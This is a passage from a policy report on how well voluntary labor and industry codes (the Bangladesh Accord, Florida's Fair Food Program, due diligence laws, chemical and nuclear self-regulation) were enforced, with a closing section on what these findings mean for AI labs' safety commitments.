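More importantly, the Alliance might have been much weaker without the Accord. Donaghey and Reinecke, who interviewed 69 people involved in the two programs between 2013 and 2015, found that comparisons with the Accord pushed the Alliance to do more. For example, it created its labor committee under this pressure, and nine months after its launch it added a rule against punishing workers who raised safety concerns. So we can't tell from the results what a voluntary program would have achieved on its own. But they suggest that much of the improvement in both programs came from features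 they shared, particularly qualified engineers, public reports and a credible threat to cut off a factory. Boudreau's results on the Alliance's monitoring are consistent with this.

The two programs differed more in how they treated workers. If an Accord factory retaliated against a worker for raising a safety concern, every Accord brand had to stop buying from it, whereas the Alliance let each brand decide. At Dress and Dismatic, a factory in Dhaka, managers forced nine workers out after the union reported that a floor was overloaded. The Accord ordered the factory to reinstate them with back pay, which it did in December 2015. But the owner of BEO Apparel, which supplied the discount chain Lidl, closed the factory rather than reinstate 48 workers whom managers had fired for attending a safety meeting.

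Workers sometimes got help faster from the Alliance than from the Accord. When the Alliance closed an unsafe factory, it paid workers up to two months' wages from its own fund, often starting within days. Under the Accord, unions had to negotiate compensation with the employer. This was supposed to get workers more, but of eight factories that shut, workers had received everything they were due at one and part of it at three. The other four cases were still unresolved. Even some unions that had signed the Accord preferred the Alliance's speed. The Alliance's telephone helpline had taken 98,580 calls by October 2016, most not about safety, while the Accord had received 67 formal complaints. Most workers had no union, which made it difficult to file a formal complaint.

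Donaghey and Reinecke argue that the Accord was building unions' ability to look after workers after outsiders left, which the Alliance did not attempt. That may well be true, but a worker who has just lost her job might reasonably prefer the money.

### From Bangladesh to Pakistan

The Accord has outlasted the Alliance, which ended in late 2018 after five years. The Accord was also due to last five years, but its signatories replaced it with a three-year agreement in 2018 and have renewed it twice since, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

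Through the winter of 2018–19, a legal dispute left it unclear whether the Accord could keep working in Bangladesh, and hearings were repeatedly postponed, according to a timeline in Sheng Lu Fashion's *Rana Plaza six years on* (2019). IndustriALL's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord* reports that in May 2019 the Accord agreed with the factory owners' association to hand its work to a new national body. This body, the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, took over in June 2020. Factory owners had no seat on the Accord's steering committee, but they help govern the council alongside brands and unions. That gives them some influence over the inspection of their own factories, which is a familiar risk, but it also made the program easier for Bangladesh to accept.

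The brands' obligations to the unions remained in a separate contract. In 2021 this became the International Accord, which could extend to other countries. It kept the main features of the original, including legal enforceability and the duty to pay suppliers enough for safe workplaces, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh campaigners and labour activists celebrate new accord on health & safety*. The current version took effect in November 2023 for three years and renews automatically for three more. Under the International Accord (2023), the chief safety officer must still be independent of companies, unions and factories.

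Pakistan got its own agreement in January 2023, more than ten years after the Ali Enterprises fire, and inspections began that autumn. Brands and trade unions renewed the agreement from January 2026, and it is due to roll over at the end of that year and run until December 2029. More than 100 brands had signed the renewal by February, but four that buy from Pakistan, including Hugo Boss, said they did not intend to sign, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026).

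The International Accord announced that 300 brands had signed it by September 2026, the most for any version, and that they bought from more than 2,000 factories with over 3.4 million workers in the two countries. But brands are free to leave each time an agreement expires. Only 77 had signed the 2021 version when it took effect, though over 175 had done so within a year. A binding contract makes it hard for a company to abandon a promise before the term ends, but does much less to stop it from declining to renew. The automatic renewals in the latest agreements should help.

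### Higher standards and lower wages

Safer buildings do not necessarily leave workers better off overall. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020), in *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, used six rounds of Bangladesh's labor force survey, from 2003 to 2016, to study what happened to garment workers after Rana Plaza. They compared garment workers with workers in a weighted mix of other industries, chosen so that its pay and conditions closely matched the garment industry's before the collapse. The difference between the two groups after the collapse is their estimate of the effect.

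The researchers reported in a VoxEU column on an earlier version of the study that working conditions, including health and safety and non-wage benefits, improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Women's wages rose by about 20% in 2013, relative to the comparison group, but the gain was gone by 2015, and by 2016 their wages were 25% lower. In the 2020 version, the eventual fall is 20%. By 2016, women were also working 3.4 more hours a week and were less likely to have a written contract. Men's wages hardly changed.

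These results measure the combined effect of all the changes after the collapse, so they can't show that the Accord lowered women's pay. The government raised the minimum wage, both safety programs began, and foreign buyers became more reluctant to use small subcontractors. These changes probably had different effects. The minimum wage increase, for instance, would explain women's early gains but not their later losses.

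The researchers suggest that factories under pressure to improve conditions and keep prices down may have saved money on women's wages. Anner's survey makes this more believable, because it found that buyers were paying less while factories had to pay for repairs. If the researchers are right, the weakest part of the Accord may have been clause 22, under which the brands were supposed to bear part of the cost.

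### Florida's Fair Food Program

A smaller program in the United States tried to deal with the cost directly. Tomato pickers in Florida had long suffered from low pay, sexual harassment and, in the worst cases, forced labor. A federal prosecutor once called the area around Immokalee, where many of them live, "ground zero for modern slavery". The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organization, put pressure on the companies that bought the tomatoes because the growers had refused to negotiate.

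Under the resulting Fair Food Program, buyers sign contracts with the coalition promising to buy Florida tomatoes only from growers who follow a code that workers helped write, and to stop buying from any grower the program suspends. Buyers also pay a premium of about a penny a pound, which growers pass on to workers with their wages. A picker used to earn roughly 50 cents for a 32-pound bucket, so a premium on every pound could have raised that by more than half. Workers have received less because much of the crop goes to buyers outside the program.

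Workers learn about the code in paid sessions on the farm and can call a complaint line at any hour. A separate body, the Fair Food Standards Council, investigates their complaints and audits the farms. Its auditors try to interview at least half the workers present, which makes it much harder for a manager to coach them all. A grower found using forced labor is suspended and loses its sales to every participating buyer until it is readmitted.

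The program covers about 90% of Florida's tomato production and some 30,000 workers. Its 14 large buyers, including McDonald's, Whole Foods and Walmart, had paid more than $25 million in premiums by about 2017. The law professor James Brudney and the policy researcher Susan Marquis each studied the program closely and thought it had greatly improved conditions. But they relied on interviews and the program's own records, and did not compare its farms with similar ones outside it. Their work is therefore good evidence that the complaint system works, but weaker evidence of how much of the improvement the program caused.

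Florida also had advantages that Bangladesh did not. The farms were close together, the workers had one organization to represent them, and American law applied to everyone involved.

### Why companies signed

The Accord would probably not have existed without Rana Plaza. Campaigners and Bangladeshi unions had proposed a similar agreement in 2012. It would have taken effect once four companies signed, but fewer than four did, even after a fire at the Tazreen factory in Bangladesh killed 112 workers that November. Five months later the Rana Plaza collapse killed about ten times as many people, and dozens of companies signed the Accord within weeks.

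Brands could sign the Accord so quickly because unions and campaigners had already drafted most of it, and because global union federations could sign on the workers' behalf and later take the brands to arbitration. Few workers in Bangladesh belonged to a union at the time. Only 65 of the roughly 1,500 factories in the Accord had one, so the federations supplied much of the staff and bargaining power that local unions lacked.

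Campaigners directed public anger at particular companies. They started with H&M and then turned to its competitors, according to WSR Network. This worked partly because a company that pays for safer factories on its own may lose business to one that doesn't, but the disadvantage shrinks if its main rivals sign too.

The Fair Food Program shows that codes can become enforceable without a sudden disaster, but the process took much longer. The coalition began boycotting Taco Bell in 2001 and took four years to get the chain's parent company to sign. Most of Florida's growers joined only at the end of 2010, after other large buyers had signed. Walmart joined in 2014, a year after helping to set up the Alliance to avoid the Accord's obligations, so it was evidently willing to make some promises to workers' organizations when the terms suited it.

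## What happened when governments turned codes into law?

The Accord binds only the brands that choose to sign it, and they can leave when it expires. A law can cover every company above a certain size. Governments and courts have tried four ways of turning promises about factories into legal obligations:

| Route | Main examples | What the company must do | What can happen if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
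| Truthful statements | *Kasky v. Nike* | Tell customers the truth about its factories | Court order, repayment of money |
| Disclosure | California and UK acts | Publish what it does about forced labor | Court order to publish |
| Due diligence | French, German and EU laws | Look for abuses in its supply chain and act on them | Court orders, fines or damages, depending on the law |
| Import ban | US law on goods from Xinjiang | Show that its goods involved no forced labor | Customs refuses the goods |

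These laws had a clearer effect on what companies publish than on how suppliers treat workers. The import ban changed companies' behavior the most, though partly by leading them to send the goods elsewhere. Germany and the European Union cut back their due diligence laws before there was much evidence on whether the laws worked.

### Suing Nike over its public statements

When the press reported on abuses at Nike's suppliers in 1996 and 1997, the company answered in press releases, letters to newspapers, and a letter to university presidents and athletic directors. It claimed that workers earned double the local minimum wage on average and got free meals and health care. It also bought full-page advertisements for a report by the former US ambassador Andrew Young, who had investigated under a contract with Nike and found no evidence of illegal or unsafe conditions.

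Marc Kasky, a San Francisco resident, sued Nike for false advertising. He had never worked in one of the factories and did not need to show that the statements had harmed him. California then let anyone bring such a case on behalf of the public, and the plaintiff only had to show that a statement was likely to deceive people.

Nike replied that the constitutional right to free speech barred the lawsuit, and two lower courts agreed. The California Supreme Court reversed those decisions in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* (2002), on a 4–3 vote according to FIRE's *Nike, Inc., et al. v. Marc Kasky*. It held that Nike's statements were commercial speech because the company had made factual claims about its own operations to its customers in order to sell its products. A government may ban false commercial speech outright, while political speech gets much stronger protection. Nike could still defend its labor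 practices in public, but its factual claims had to be true.

No court ever decided whether Nike's statements were false. The US Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it in June 2003 without ruling on the main question. That September, Nike settled for $1.5 million, which went to the Fair Labor Association (2003), already an inspector of some of Nike's suppliers. According to RCFP's *Nike settles controversial First Amendment case* (2003), the association was to spend the money on workplace programs over three years. The settlement equaled about half a day of Nike's 1997 spending on advertising and marketing, which was almost $1 billion for the year.

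Free-speech advocates worried that companies would respond by saying less, and Nike did withhold its corporate responsibility report during the case. Its next report, in 2005, came with a list of its supplier factories. That was a real improvement in openness, but campaigners were also pressing the company, so the lawsuit may have had little to do with it.

Lawsuits like Kasky's also give companies a reason to make vaguer promises. In 2004, California voters made such cases harder to bring by limiting private lawsuits to people who had lost money or property themselves.

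### Why workers could not enforce Walmart's code

Kasky could sue because Nike had made claims to customers. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether employees of Walmart's suppliers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua could enforce a code of conduct directly.

The workers alleged that Walmart knew its suppliers often broke its code. They said only 8% of its audits in 2004 were unannounced, and that its inspectors faced pressure to write positive reports about factories that broke the rules. They also blamed Walmart's low prices and short deadlines for the violations. The workers lost even though the court had to assume at this stage that their factual claims were true.

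Their most promising argument was that Walmart had written the code into its contracts with suppliers. Someone outside a contract can sometimes enforce it if the parties meant it to benefit that person. Walmart stated in these contracts that it "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection", to make sure suppliers followed the code.

But that sentence appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection". The contract let Walmart cancel a supplier's orders if the supplier broke the code, but it set no consequence for Walmart if Walmart never inspected. The judges concluded that Walmart had kept a right to inspect without taking on a duty to inspect.

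The workers' other arguments failed too:

- Walmart was not their joint employer, because it set prices, deadlines and quality standards but did not direct their daily work.
- It was not negligent, because it had no duty to protect them. Any inspections it carried out were voluntary and did not create one.
- It did not have to give up profits it had made from their mistreatment, because the connection between a buyer and its supplier's employees was too remote.

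Walmart could therefore impose a code on factories, punish them for breaking it and tell the public about it, without owing the workers anything. The suppliers had made their binding promises to Walmart. The wording mattered a great deal, and a company's lawyers usually write it.

### Laws that require disclosure

California's Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010, in effect since 2012, applies to retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have worldwide sales above $100 million. They must state on their websites what they do about slavery and human trafficking in five areas: checking their supply chains for risks, auditing suppliers, having suppliers certify their materials, holding staff and contractors to internal standards, and training. A company that does nothing can comply by saying so. If a company publishes nothing, the state's attorney general can ask a court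 to order it to publish.

Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 has a similar rule for companies with a turnover of at least £36 million. They must publish a statement every year, which the board approves and a director signs, but the statement can say that the company has taken no steps against slavery. An independent review for the government in 2019 estimated that more than a third of the companies covered were not complying. The government had never used its power to take a company to court for this.

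Companies seem to have complied better in California. In *Mandated Social Disclosure*, Birkey, Guidry and colleagues (2018) found fairly high compliance among 105 retailers but judged the disclosures more symbolic than substantive. A company can truthfully report that it audits its suppliers even if the audits miss most of the abuse.

A disclosure law can protect companies from lawsuits. In 2015 a federal judge in California dismissed a case by customers who argued that Nestlé should have warned them that its cat food might contain fish caught with forced labor. He reasoned that the state had already decided what companies must disclose about forced labor, so a company that met those requirements did not have to print more on the label.

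Neither act requires anyone to measure forced labor before and after a company publishes its statement. Writing the statement may lead some managers to look at their suppliers for the first time, but there is little evidence of how often this happens.

### Laws that require due diligence

A due diligence law requires companies to find and address human rights harms in their supply chains. France passed the first broad one in 2017. It covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, which must publish and carry out a "vigilance plan". The plan must include a map of the risks, regular checks on subsidiaries and suppliers, steps to prevent serious harm, a way for people to raise concerns, and a way to track whether the steps work.

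Unions and other groups with a legitimate interest can give a company three months' notice and then ask a court to order it to comply. Victims can sue for damages, but they must prove that the company's failure caused their injury, which may be difficult if the harm happened at a distant supplier. The French parliament also wanted fines of up to €10 million, but the Constitutional Council struck them down because the law's terms were too vague to justify punishment.

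La Poste, the French postal service, was the first company to lose on the merits. A union had sued over how the company handled risks that included undocumented workers at its subcontractors. In December 2023 a Paris court ordered La Poste to produce a more precise risk map, base its checks of subcontractors on that map, and improve its systems for complaints and monitoring. The court would not order the specific protective measures the union wanted, because it considered those the company's choice. An appeal court upheld the ruling in June 2025.

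La Poste therefore had to write a better plan. This might improve conditions, since a company that knows which subcontractors are riskiest can check those first. But the judgment concerns the quality of the plan, so a company could comply without changing anything for workers.

Germany passed its Supply Chain Due Diligence Act in 2021. It took effect in 2023 and has covered companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country since 2024. The law requires them to check their supply chains for human rights and environmental risks, set up a complaints system and respond to violations (van Rinsum, 2026, *Reformpaket der Koalition*). The duties are strongest for direct suppliers. A company has to investigate indirect suppliers, such as a workshop that secretly sews part of an order, only when it has specific signs of a problem.

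The German law relies on a federal regulator, BAFA. BAFA can fine companies millions or even billions of euros, depending on their turnover, according to ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*.

Some evidence suggests that companies changed their behavior. Germanwatch and Misereor's *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettengesetz* (2026) collects examples involving exploitation in road transport, fair wages, exposure to toxic pesticides and freedom of association. The freedom of association examples are especially interesting because voluntary codes did almost nothing for workers who wanted a union. However, Germanwatch and Misereor are campaign groups that support the law and chose the cases to show that it works, so we can't infer from them how common such changes are.

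Opponents argue that the law hurts the people it is meant to protect, because companies stop buying from poor countries. iwd's *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung*, from an institute close to employers, reports that German goods imports from developing countries fell by 22% in 2023, the law's first year. The concern is reasonable, since workers gain nothing if the buyer leaves. But Germany's total imports also fell that year as energy prices dropped and its economy weakened. There is no comparison with similar countries that had no such law, so most of the 22% drop could have other causes.

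### How Germany and the EU cut back

The German government began weakening the law less than three years after it took effect. In September 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to end the requirement that companies publish annual reports. The bill also affects nine of the law's thirteen administrative offenses, according to WPK's *Immediate Relief for Companies under the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act*. Companies would still have to keep internal records of their due diligence, which BAFA could inspect (Rödl, 2025).

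The government acted before parliament voted. Later that month, the economics ministry told BAFA to pursue only "serious" violations, and in November BAFA's online form for annual reports was switched off, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026).

By August 2026 the Bundestag had debated the bill but not voted on it, so the original law remained in force. BAFA's supply chain department had 83 of its planned 101 staff. Only 38 of them worked on supply chain controls, and two people were running all eight units. ZDFheute obtained an internal letter in which the ministry welcomed BAFA's use of the department's staff for other work. Companies still have the same legal duties, but BAFA is much less likely to catch violations.

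The EU adopted its own Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024. A directive is an instruction to member countries, which then have to pass national laws to carry it out. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) narrowed it before it had applied to any company:

| | 2024 version | After February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees needed to fall under the law | More than 1,000 | More than 5,000 |
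| Worldwide turnover needed as well | More than €450 million | More than €1.5 billion |
| Upper limit on fines | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Lawsuits by victims | Common EU rules on liability | Left to national law |
| Companies must comply | In stages from July 2027 | From July 2029 |

The earlier 5% figure comes from Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* (2026). The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €2 billion is now €60 million. Under the earlier figure, it would have been at least €100 million.

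The duties are narrower too. A company first works out where in its supply chain harm is most likely, using only reasonably available information, so it generally doesn't question its suppliers at this stage. It then looks more closely at the areas where harm seems most likely and most severe. The regulator can't fine a company for missing an abuse if it took appropriate steps.

Some of this is sensible, because large companies were sending long questionnaires to small suppliers, and nobody can find every abuse in a supply chain with thousands of factories. But the easiest information to get about a factory is often what its managers or auditors wanted buyers to see.

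The Business and Human Rights Centre called the changes a "massive rollback" but still considered the directive a landmark because it will require very large companies to carry out due diligence across their global supply chains.

Governments are also treating the EU rules as an upper limit for their own laws. In July 2026 Germany's governing parties agreed to adopt the rules without going further, which would leave the German law covering about 150 companies, van Rinsum reported. A clause in the directive is meant to stop countries from using it to justify lowering existing protections, but the preamble to the 2026 changes allows them to adjust their laws to match the directive, including the number of companies covered. On November 25, 2026, Switzerland's government proposed a due diligence law that goes no further than the EU's. It would cover 30 to 60 companies, according to the Schweizer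 Bundesrat's *Neues Gesetz für die nachhaltige Unternehmensführung* (2026).

### Blocking goods at the border

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which the United States began enforcing in June 2022, puts the burden of proof on the company. Customs officers must presume that forced labor was used to make any goods that come wholly or partly from Xinjiang, or from companies on a US government list. Xinjiang is a region of western China where the government has moved Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities into state-run labor programs. To bring the goods in, an importer must either show that they have no connection to Xinjiang or the listed companies, or prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that no forced labor was involved.

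By the summer of 2025, customs officers had stopped more than 16,000 shipments worth almost $3.7 billion and refused entry to more than 10,000 of them, according to the US Department of Homeland Security. These figures show that the law is being enforced, but they don't measure how much forced labor it prevented. A fall in detentions would also be hard to interpret, since importers might have switched to suppliers that don't use forced labor or found better ways to hide where their cotton came from.

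Companies changed where they bought materials, particularly in the solar industry, which had relied heavily on Xinjiang for polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels. But Crawford and Murphy (2023) found in *Over-Exposed* that some manufacturers had set up separate supply chains, one free of Xinjiang materials for the United States and another for everyone else. Where the panels are sold makes little difference to a worker in Xinjiang. The ban would probably do more if other large markets adopted it, just as a threat to leave a factory does more when several brands make it.

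It also has drawbacks that the other laws mostly avoid. An importer may lose weeks proving that its goods were made without forced labor, and a company may avoid a whole region rather than try to improve conditions there. Avoiding a region is easier to defend in Xinjiang than it would be in Bangladesh, because the state runs the labor programs in Xinjiang and outside pressure on a single factory is unlikely to free anyone.

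### When a certificate counts as diligence

Companies subject to due diligence laws need to show that they made a reasonable effort, and an audit certificate is convenient evidence. Suppose a brand subject to such a law had been buying from Ali Enterprises in early September 2012, days before the fire. It could have shown the regulator a new SA8000 certificate and an audit that recorded unlocked exits, and the regulator might well have decided that the brand had done enough.

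The EU's 2026 changes make this more likely. They explicitly allow companies to get the information they need from industry and multi-stakeholder initiatives. A company may ask a supplier with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if it can't reasonably get it another way, and most garment factories are smaller than that. The directive does not treat joining an initiative or holding a certificate as proof of compliance, but relying on either will often be the cheapest option, even if the checks behind it are weak.

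Due diligence laws could encourage brands to comply only on paper. A misleading certificate that protects a brand's reputation under a voluntary code may also protect the brand from a fine under a due diligence law. That would give the brand another reason not to look too closely at how the auditor reached its conclusion.

The American import ban is less vulnerable to this. US officials do not consider audits in Xinjiang credible, because workers there can't speak freely. Several auditing firms, including RINA, said in 2020 that they would stop working there. Importers usually have to trace their materials instead, with purchase records from each stage of production. These records can be forged, but customs officers can sometimes test the goods, for example by analyzing cotton fibers to determine where the cotton was grown.

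Under a due diligence law, regulators could send their own inspectors to a random sample of certified factories, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution audits. This would be difficult abroad because a German official has no right to enter a factory in Karachi, but a company could make such access a condition of its supplier contracts.

### Did voluntary codes delay the law or prepare it?

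Critics of codes point out that Nike wrote its code in 1992, and that France did not require companies to look for abuses in their supply chains until 25 years later. They argue that codes let brands tell politicians they were already dealing with the problem. The delay alone is weak evidence for this. Governments might have been just as slow without codes, because brands wanted cheap goods and the affected workers could not vote in those governments' elections.

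The content of the laws is some evidence that codes prepared the way for them. The five headings in California's disclosure act include supplier audits, supplier certification and internal standards, which brands had been using for years. The French, German and EU laws require companies to take steps that the United Nations and the OECD had recommended as voluntary guidance. Companies that already took those steps also had a reason to want their competitors to do the same. In January 2025, Unilever, Nestlé and Primark were among a group that urged the European Commission not to reopen the EU directive.

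Germany provides the best evidence, and it supports both arguments. In 2016 its government asked companies to carry out due diligence voluntarily, and set a target for at least half of those with more than 500 employees to do so by 2020. In 2018 the governing parties agreed to legislate if voluntary action fell short. A government survey in 2020 found that only 13–17% of companies met the standard, and parliament passed the law in 2021.

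The voluntary period delayed the German law by up to five years, but it also produced a standard for companies and a measurement showing that most of them didn't meet it. This made it much harder to argue that a law was unnecessary. The voluntary period had this effect because the government had set a target and a deadline in advance and had arranged for someone to check compliance, whereas few voluntary codes included any of these.

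Even then, keeping the law was harder than passing it. Germany's conservatives pressed for much weaker rules at the EU level and largely got them. Companies the law no longer covers will again decide for themselves how closely to look at their suppliers.

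## How far do findings about factories apply to AI labs?

Findings about auditing factories apply fairly well to AI labs, but findings about enforcement apply less well because a brand's code of conduct binds its suppliers, while a lab's safety commitment binds the lab itself.

When a brand limits overtime, its suppliers pay for it by hiring more people or turning down work, and the brand can threaten to order elsewhere if they don't comply. A lab that keeps a promise to hold back a dangerous model loses the sales itself, and it rarely has a single customer with that kind of power over it. The best evidence on enforcement, from the Alliance's monitoring in Bangladesh and from Gap's audit grades, concerns large buyers and smaller suppliers, so it doesn't show that Walmart or Gap would have kept an expensive promise about their own behavior.

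A lab's managers can discover a breach more easily than a brand can, because they can ask the people who ran the safety tests. But this helps only if they want to keep the promise, and they have a reason not to if keeping it is expensive.

### Promises about a brand's own buying

A lab's commitment is more like a brand's promise about its own purchasing. The brand sets the price and deadline for each order, and either can make its labor code impossible for the factory to follow. Suppose a factory can sew 10,000 shirts a week within legal hours, and a brand orders 60,000 for delivery in four weeks. The factory must either run illegal overtime or pass a third of the order to another workshop.

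Codes mostly left this out. Of the eight supply chain initiatives that MSI Integrity examined closely, only two recognized the need for it. Many initiatives instead gave the duties to producers and sometimes made them pay for certification, a cost that an employer might recover by neglecting safety. Brands helped write these rules, which unsurprisingly required more of suppliers than of brands.

There are therefore few promises of this kind to study, and brands' record on them is mixed. Brands in the Bangladesh Accord seem to have fallen short on their vague promise to make repairs affordable, while buyers in Florida's Fair Food Program paid the promised premiums to tomato pickers. The Florida promise specified an amount, so buyers could hardly dispute what it meant. For the same reason, a lab is probably more likely to keep a promise to test each model for six weeks than one to test it thoroughly.

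A lab's release date is the equivalent of a factory's delivery deadline. If managers set the date before the safety tests are finished, the testers may have to cut the tests short or ask for an unwelcome delay. A safety framework with strict risk thresholds but no minimum testing time has much the same gap as a labor code with no rules on purchasing.

### Complaints, visibility and repair

An underpaid garment worker usually knows she is underpaid. She may be afraid to complain, but a researcher can interview her and a union can sign a contract on her behalf. The severe risks in the labs' frameworks, such as help with a biological weapon, fall on members of the public who can't tell when a lab has put them at risk. No organization represents them the way the global union federations represented workers in Bangladesh, and both differences make AI commitments less likely to hold than labor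 codes.

A lab's own employees are in the best position to complain. They may know which tests the lab skipped, and they can find another job more easily than a garment worker can. But they may own shares in the company or have signed confidentiality agreements, so relying on them alone would be unwise.

Whether a lab's breaches are easier to see than a factory's depends on the promise. Outsiders can test a released model remotely, which nobody can do with a factory. They can't do this with a model that a lab uses only internally. Even with full access, they may disagree about whether the lab's tests were good enough. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. Labs are thus more likely to keep promises about released models or published documents than those about internal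 models or the quality of their testing.

The small number of labs should help commitments hold. A large brand may buy from hundreds of factories, while only six companies agreed to the White House accord. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this makes frontier AI relatively easy for the law to follow without a large increase in the state's capacity. Cooperation is also easier in a small group. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes free riding, in which a firm benefits from its industry's good name while leaving others to do the work. Six companies can watch each other for this more easily than a thousand can. However, a government or large customer that depends on one of a few leading labs may hesitate to cut it off, whereas a brand can replace one bad factory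 among hundreds.

AI rules also become outdated much faster than factory rules. A requirement to keep fire exits unlocked should still make sense in thirty years, but new abilities can make a test for AI models obsolete within months. Labs therefore need to revise their frameworks, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether a lab has made an honest update or weakened its commitment. A brand that dropped its rule on fire exits would clearly be backing down. This difference makes AI commitments less likely to hold once they become burdensome.

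Some AI failures are easy to repair. A lab that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it the same day, while some Bangladeshi factories were still waiting for structural repairs after five years. But a lab can't retrieve model weights that somebody has stolen or that it has published for download. And no company can undo deaths, whether from a factory fire or an attack that an AI model made possible.

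The size of the possible harm also weakens the threat of having to pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses "judgment-proof" firms, which don't have enough money to cover the damage they might cause. Suppose a lab with assets of $100 billion causes $1 trillion of harm. It can lose only a tenth of that, so the prospect of paying gives it too little reason to be careful. In the compliance model used for factories, this caps the lab's loss if caught, however bad the disaster. Promises about the worst risks are therefore less likely to hold than promises about ordinary ones.

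### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Like AI labs, chemical companies have made promises about their own conduct, so their record is in some ways a better guide to the labs than the record of clothing brands.

In December 1984, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed chemical companies in general, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, responded with a program called Responsible Care, which all of its roughly 180 members had to join.

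The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The pollution code required continuing reductions but didn't specify how large they should be, and each firm set its own targets, much as each lab now chooses its own risk thresholds. Firms graded their own progress every year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association could expel a member but had never done so for failing to follow the codes. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because American competition law restricts how far competitors can punish one another. Labs that try to enforce shared standards among themselves could face the same problem.

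In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner, using reports that factories had to file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They added up each facility's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared the total with the amount expected from a facility of that size in the same branch of the industry. The study therefore had a measure of the harm itself and a comparison group, which most research on factory codes lacks.

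Dirtier firms were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to similar facilities. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and improvement sped up after 1990, but mostly among firms outside the program. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have concealed poor performance, because clean and dirty firms could both cite the program and outsiders couldn't easily tell them apart.

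King and Lenox's finding that members did worse is less certain than their finding that members did no better. When they controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that estimate relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

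In a later working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with some of these problems. They followed 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms from 1988 to 2001. To separate the program's effect from existing differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't, they looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might make the company more likely to join, but shouldn't directly change how much its plant in Louisiana pollutes.

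The study found no sign that membership in the program reduced air pollution per employee. The 95% confidence interval for its main estimate ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. In some versions of the analysis, members polluted 7–9% more than comparable non-members, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 6% a year. Only about 1% of participating plants showed a clear reduction because of the program.

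Neither study covers the program in its present form. Before 2002 it did not require outside certification. *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry*, from the American Chemistry Council (the same trade association under a new name), reports that companies must now have third-party audits. The audits may have helped, though the evidence from factories suggests that this depends on who chooses and pays the auditors.

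### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear companies also reacted to an accident that damaged their whole industry, and they seem to have done much better. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

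About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people evaluates each plant. The team includes staff from other companies' plants, who know the work and are hard to fool. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies and look at maintenance, training and management. The company's chief executive then gets a private rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin), and later teams check whether the plant fixed its problems.

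If a company doesn't respond, INPO can go to its chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. By 2007 INPO had never needed to suspend a company, but a suspended company would have had trouble getting insurance. Many of the companies are insured by a mutual insurer that they own together, and this insurer can read INPO's reports. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also shut down a plant. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

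A nuclear company can't choose a more lenient inspector than INPO, and its competitors have good reason to want to hear bad news about its plant, since another accident could threaten them all. These pressures work against audit capture, which would otherwise seem likely because the companies pay for INPO, their executives fill its board, and about a third of its technical staff are on loan. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill similarly argued that an industry's reputation and perhaps its survival depend on its worst performers.

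In the early 1980s, a typical U.S. nuclear plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median output was above 91%, and most plants had none of these shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. The NRC still works alongside INPO, and the two jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026. The NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top category for 2025, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

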